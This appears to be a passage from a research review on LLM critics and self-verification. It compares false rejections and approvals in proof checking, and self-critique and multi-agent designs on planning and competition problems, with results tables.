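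Kong and colleagues, by contrast, attributed nearly all of the GPT-5.5 false rejections they examined to excessive strictness. The supposedly valid proofs in their benchmark probably contain fewer serious errors, because experts had already looked for fatal ones. In both results, a strong critic's objections usually have some basis, but the results differ on how often the fault is serious enough to reject the proof.

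This is a change from weaker models, but strictness still has a drawback. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes a system for open mathematical problems, reports that its critic helped keep out incorrect solutions on almost every problem. But on one problem, the critic rejected at every stage a solution that human referees later judged correct apart from minor revisions. On another, it accepted a solution that depended on a technical claim the cited references didn't prove. Making the critic stricter to prevent that second mistake would probably lead it to reject more correct solutions.

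Newer critics can still be too lenient. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, the checker's wrong approvals outnumbered its wrong rejections by ten to three. Two of the wrongly rejected solutions reused a similar argument several times, which the checker treated as a flaw.

### Does the content of a critique help?

A critique can improve an answer through its verdict, which can prompt the solver to try again, or through its content, which can explain what to change. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* separated these effects by replacing the critic with a program that always gave the right verdict.

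GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds: the Game of 24, coloring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a color, planning moves to rearrange stacks of blocks (Blocksworld), and the same planning task with the actions given unrelated names (Mystery Blocksworld). The table shows the percentage it solved in one attempt and in up to 15 attempts with different kinds of feedback.

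| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as its own critic | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | Program checks, solver gets no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Network coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The fall from 16% to 2% on network coloring is an extreme case of over-rejection. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colorings. Its critiques often described links that didn't exist. When the solver found a valid coloring, the critic would usually reject it, and the solver would replace it with a worse one.

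When the program checked the answers, most of the gains remained even if the solver was not told that it had failed and was just asked the same question again. The paper concludes that the benefit came largely from having many guesses and a reliable way to recognize a correct one. This fits three of the tasks well, but on Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 68% for repeated guessing. That difference is too large to dismiss, so the content of a critique can matter when it is accurate and the solver can use it.

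These results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and later models did much better as their own critics. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro critiqued and revised its own Blocksworld plans for up to ten rounds. Its success rate rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when it took a vote across five critiques of each plan. With perfect feedback from a program, the rate reached 91.5%.

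For each action in the plan, the critic in that study had to look up the preconditions, such as the hand being empty before it picks up a block, check whether they held, and write out the resulting arrangement of blocks. These checks can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones. Even so, the critic's most common mistake was approving a wrong plan, and it rarely rejected a correct one.

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the critic's instructions, using 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks. The model solved about 56% of them before any critique. After revision, it solved 79.5% with the full instructions, 74.4% without the rules of the task, 64.0% when the three-part procedure was also removed, and 57.5% when the critic was no longer asked to verify each action either. The last critic, told only to verify the plan by a chain of thought, therefore barely helped. This is good evidence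 that a more thorough critique can find more errors without raising many false objections, at least when the task supplies exact rules to check.

Mathematical arguments seldom come with such a list. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on competition problems, descriptions of the defects led to some extra repairs, but most repairs didn't depend on the descriptions.

### When the solver doesn't use the critique

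An accurate critique doesn't improve the result if the solver keeps its answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organizing several copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition problems. In the first, a planner outlined an approach, an executor solved the problem, and a reviewer sent criticism back to the executor. In the second, three peers discussed a shared answer and submitted it only when all three approved.

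| | Separate reviewer | Three peers |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms that identified a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticisms that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after useful criticism | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept despite a false objection | 92% | 71% |
| Problems finally solved | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer was more accurate, but the executor usually kept its answer even after useful criticism. This also protected it from false objections, as in Tanveer's experiment. The peers accepted more bad advice but still solved more problems, although they used about 50% more tokens.

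The second design also let any peer replace the shared answer, which makes a change after criticism more likely regardless of how the solver receives that criticism. The researchers therefore also varied how the executor in the first design received criticism. When they required it to acknowledge each critique, it changed its answer after only 17.5% of useful criticisms, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. The executor could follow the instruction by mentioning the objection without changing its answer.

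Placing the critique directly in the executor's working context did better, with 86.3% of problems solved. Yang, Jiang and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that more direct criticism is easier to use. But only 22.7% of useful criticisms changed the next answer, a smaller share than in the original design, so the improvement can't have come simply from the executor following more of the advice.
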